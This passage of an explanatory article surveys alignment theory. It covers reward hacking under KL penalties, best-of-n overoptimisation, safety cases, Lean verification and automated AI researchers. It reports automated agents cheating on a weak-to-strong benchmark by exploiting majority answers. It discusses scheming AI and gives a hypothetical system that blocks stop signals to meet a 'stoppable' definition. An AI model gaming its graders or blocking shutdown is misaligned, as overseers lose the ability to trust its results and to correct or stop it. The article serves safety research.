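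Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. For example, suppose the chance that it overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t². A model can then gain 10 points on average in different ways:

| Size of error exploited | Original frequency | New frequency | KL divergence |
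|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats |
| 1 million points | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats |

The penalty for exploiting an error shrinks as the error gets more extreme. In the second row, the model answers exactly as before 99.999% of the time, so its reward is much higher but it is no more useful. If errors were light-tailed, with probability e^(−t) of exceeding t, the penalty for gaining 10 points this way would be about 10 nats, however large the error was.

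Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for light-tailed errors. If these errors are unrelated to an answer's real quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes average quality grow without limit. Scores from the two open reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed. However, they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice and warn that future reward models could have heavier tails. They also show only that the catastrophic solutions exist, not that training would find them.

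Other ways to measure distance give more weight to large increases in an answer's probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study one family of these, the Rényi divergences, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. At one extreme, a Rényi divergence equals the KL divergence, and at the other it depends only on the answer whose probability has grown most. They prove that limiting a suitable Rényi divergence also limits the average reward, even when rewards have a certain kind of heavy tail. In their experiments, a Rényi penalty kept the training reward closer to a more trusted reward than a KL penalty did.

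### When more selection makes answers worse

The milder problem of overoptimisation is much easier to observe. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they selected answers more and more strongly with a small reward model, the large one's scores rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, a simple curve fitted the large model's scores:

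score = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches that divergence with about 147 samples, and drawing more makes the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to their measurements. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) instead derives a turning point from how a reward model scores right and wrong answers. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ_c (correct) and μ_w (wrong) and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n scores from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). If right answers score better on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer eventually catches up with the best right one, at about:

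n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

When the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 3,000. If the wrong answers' standard deviation rises to 1.6, n* falls to about 260. The turning point is very sensitive to how the reward model scores unusual wrong answers. To measure that, developers need to know which answers are wrong, and they often won't when supervising a superhuman system. *Whether or Where?* (2026) presents a similar diagnostic as a pre-release audit that requires an independent source of correct answers.

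### Ruling methods out and choosing between them

Results like these suggest that theory might help even without a full guarantee, and the easiest way may be to find obstacles. One counterexample can refute the claim that a KL penalty always prevents reward hacking, and theorists can construct it in a much simpler setting than a real language model. Developers who know about it can cap the reward or use a different penalty. Finding such obstacles is one of Resolution's aims. It is also a reason Resolution gives for staying independent of AI companies, because an outside organisation can be more vocal if obstacles are all it finds.

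Showing that an obstacle exists requires few assumptions, but the result can mislead if it relies on an unnatural counterexample. Obfuscated arguments were a convincing obstacle for debate partly because human debaters had used them. When a counterexample is purely mathematical, researchers need an experiment to test whether training ever produces anything like it.

Theory can also help developers choose between training methods before they spend money on large experiments. Here is a toy model that takes a few minutes to solve by hand. A model gives an ordinary answer about 99% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time, and a harmful one that fools the reward model one time in a million. The scores are 0, 1 and 1,000. Developers could choose the best of 100 answers, or train the model to maximise its average score minus 0.1 times the KL divergence. In the second case, the ideal solution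 multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/0.1) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The outcomes are:

| Method | Excellent answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| Training with a KL penalty | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| The same, with scores capped at 1 | 99.5% | 0.01% |

Capping the scores works because the harmful answer then scores no higher than an excellent one, and it starts out 10,000 times rarer. In a real system the percentages would be different, and the cap would help much less if harmful answers were as common as excellent ones. The developer is assuming that the ranking of the methods will carry over. That is a weaker assumption than expecting the numbers to carry over, but it should still be tested.

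*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses theory in this way. It proposes lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers and proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-n sampling in a simplified model. The paper says the model is meant to build intuition, not to describe language or rewards realistically. Such results could be useful within months because developers can try the better method straight away.

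### Estimates, safety cases and definitions

Estimating rare failures is valuable partly because other guarantees need the estimates. For example, a developer can't use the limit of n × p without knowing p. Importance sampling can already estimate p for named events and fixed prompts in fairly small models, and ARC's heuristic arguments might eventually cover events that sampling can't reach. If an estimate of one in a billion might be 16 times too low, a cautious developer could use p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, and the risk when picking the best of 1,000 answers would still be below one in 60,000.

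A theorem can then provide one step in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Testing might support the claim that p is at most one in a million, and engineers could check the code to confirm that the system never picks from more than 1,000 answers. The theorem then limits the risk to one in a thousand per use, and a rule that allows only 100 uses limits the total risk to 10%. The theorem itself is certain, so reviewers can concentrate on the measurements and on whether people will follow the rule. Theorists can already prove simple steps like this one, but for the important ones, such as whether continued training keeps a model honest, they have at best proofs whose assumptions nobody knows how to check.

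Even reliable steps can be hard to combine. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider ten research papers that each give some evidence that a new AI isn't scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% at first and each paper triples the odds that the AI isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3¹⁰ to one, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.002%. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and provide no evidence if it is, the chance of scheming is still about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight methods, including debate, don't handle such shared uncertainty satisfactorily.

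Good definitions may be theory's most important contribution, though their timing is the hardest to predict. For example, best-of-n sampling and KL penalties both make "stay close to the original model" precise, yet one allows harm in 0.1% of answers and the other in 48%. Developers who had only the informal phrase might not notice the difference. RESI also calls for theorists to define safety properties before trying to build systems that have them. A definition becomes useful to developers once someone can measure the property it describes or build it into a system, and there may be no adequate definition of controllability that meets either condition.

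### Could better theory make AI more dangerous?

A theory that explains why training works could also help companies build more powerful AI. This has already happened to some extent with μP, a method that came from theory and saves computation when developers train large models. Work on reward hacking also has a double use, since a model that doesn't exploit its graders is a better product. *Whether or Where?* acknowledges that its diagnostic could help someone optimise against a weak reward model.

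Bowkis and colleagues note that capability is easier to measure than alignment. This suggests that theory should add more to safety than to capability, because researchers can already improve capability by trial and error. The argument is convincing for work on obstacles and for estimates of rare failures, but less so for theories of training, because knowing which data produce which kind of model would help with both safety and capability.

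Whether a result helps depends on how much it speeds up safety work compared with capabilities work. If it brings a safety method forward by six months and superintelligence by one, people gain five months with the method before they need it, and if the numbers are reversed, they lose five months. Nobody can estimate these numbers well for a particular theorem. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after reviewing results for possible misuse. If it kept results secret, other researchers couldn't find the mistakes in them.

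### When AI proves the theorems

Theory used to be slow because few people could do it, and AI is changing this quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to a November post by the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers (roughly 325) came with proof code that a computer can check. Readers have to check the others themselves or ask another AI to.

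Resolution has applied similar methods to the mathematics behind singular learning theory. Watanabe's main proof relies on Hironaka's theorem, which shows how to replace a shape that has sharp points or crossings with a smooth one. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, a Resolution researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan that broke the proof into small steps. One agent then managed others that worked out the details and wrote them in Lean. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of code.

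This was a translation of known mathematics rather than a new theorem, but it makes new theorems easier to prove. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory. It also aims to better understand how to sample from a network's possible weights, which patterning depends on. That would help because the usual way of estimating λ goes wrong on large models.

Larger projects soon followed. In November Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a 16-million-line translation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. In December Bhatt and Kollár's *Resolutions* (2026) shared about 4.5 million lines of Lean from an anonymous sender. This code proves a counterpart of Hironaka's theorem for number systems that the original didn't cover, including those in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. If a theorem about neural networks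 is stated precisely, a shortage of mathematicians is no longer a good reason to expect its proof to take decades.

### What Lean cannot check

A checked proof is only as useful as the definitions it relies on. Suppose an AI company defines a system as "stoppable" if it always halts within one second of receiving a stop signal. A system that blocks every stop signal meets this definition because it never receives one. A proof that this system is stoppable would pass in the proof assistant Lean, even though people would be unable to stop the system.

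Such a mismatch can occur because the Lean code differs from what mathematicians meant, or because what they meant differs from how a real system works. The projects above already face the first problem. Google DeepMind warns that people still need to verify that the formal statements in *Formal Papers*, its collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, are faithful to the originals. Axiom separates code that a person has compared with the original text from code that only AI agents have written, although Lean has checked every proof in both. Bhatt and Kollár posted a language model's summaries of the code, but don't guarantee that the summaries match it.

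People can check a theorem without reading all 600,000 lines, because they need to read only its statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter. Mathematicians agreed decades ago on the right definitions for Hironaka's theorem, but they have no such agreement for honesty or controllability. AI can therefore speed up the proofs without showing which theorem would make a system safe. In 2026, Resolution suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that the best human researchers still had better judgement than AI about which theorems to prove.

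Researchers have to test for the second mismatch on trained networks. A theorem about debate, for example, may assume that both AIs play optimally, and checking the theorem in Lean won't show whether a trained network does.

### Automated researchers and their mistakes

AI might take over the empirical work too. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described an experiment at Anthropic in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong generalisation. They had to train a strong model using only labels from a weak one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

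The agents also found ways to cheat. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could do well without using the weak teacher. Limiting how often they could submit results for scoring suppressed the cheating only when the limit was extremely strict. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they hadn't adapted the method well enough.

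Anthropic's later experiment on ten kinds of alignment failure compared AI with a larger group of people. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching. Starting the AI agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

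Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The winning AI method was also the best of about 150, so its score was partly luck, as with other best-of-n selection. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Anthropic reduced this problem by testing on benchmarks that the agents never saw, and the winning methods still beat the untrained model on all ten failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the same study, cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

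Bowkis and colleagues worry about that kind of research. They call a task "crisp" if experts can reliably tell whether someone has succeeded, as with a proof, and "fuzzy" if experts can't agree on clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but it is hard to judge how much we can learn about a superintelligent model from an experiment on a small one. Proofs and benchmarks are crisp, but the final judgement that a system is safe is fuzzy and hard to supervise.

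If people use their own flawed judgements to train AIs to do research, the mistakes that survive will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some may be mistakes that no human would make. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. Such mistakes can happen even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, as they did with the 19th-century theory that light travels through an invisible "aether". But if people mistakenly judge a superintelligent system to be safe, they might not get the chance to run another experiment.

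Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Resolution, which hopes theory will help filter out errors. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good. If an experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, about 9 good and 50 bad ideas survive, so only 15% of the survivors are good. Applying a theoretical check with the same error rates to these survivors would leave about 8 good ideas and 2 or 3 bad ones, raising the share of good ideas to 77%. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the same AI designs the experiment and writes the theory, it may build the same false assumption into both.

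Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to make AI reliable at these judgements. One is scalable oversight. The other is to train the AI on similar tasks that people can check, then predict how well its skill will carry over. That prediction requires an understanding of generalisation, and much of deep-learning theory is an attempt to provide one. Automation can't simply replace the theory, because people need some of it before they can trust the automated researchers' most important conclusions.

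### New institutes and little time

Theoretical work on alignment has recently attracted much more money. Resolution began in June 2026 with researchers from Timaeus, a singular learning theory group, and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's alignment team had run the £30 million Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. Resolution has since received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, including $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

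Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September. It aims to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for measuring AI's risks and finding ways to reduce them, according to Hemmadi's (2026) *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. The institute will bring mathematicians to the San Francisco Bay Area for seminars and working groups. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the first full research semester starts in January 2027, and that the institute will skip academic peer review when it needs to publish quickly.

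Even this may be too slow. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If so, the new institute might have only two or three semesters before AI could do its members' research. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028, which would be after that point. Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In a debate published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but still saw about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029.

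If the shorter forecasts are right, there is more reason to do work that can change what developers do within months, such as finding obstacles and comparing training methods in toy models. Theories of training and new definitions of safety are more likely to be ready in time if Erdil's median date is right, although AI mathematicians could speed them up. Definitions might be worth pursuing even on the shorter forecasts, because automated researchers will need to know what to prove.

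According to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Tsimerman readily accepts that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than mathematics, especially in the short term. Gowers, a mathematician who advises the institute, argues that the mathematical work is still worth doing if it lowers the risk of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, which would save over eight million lives on average. A treaty would also give theorists more time to finish the work.
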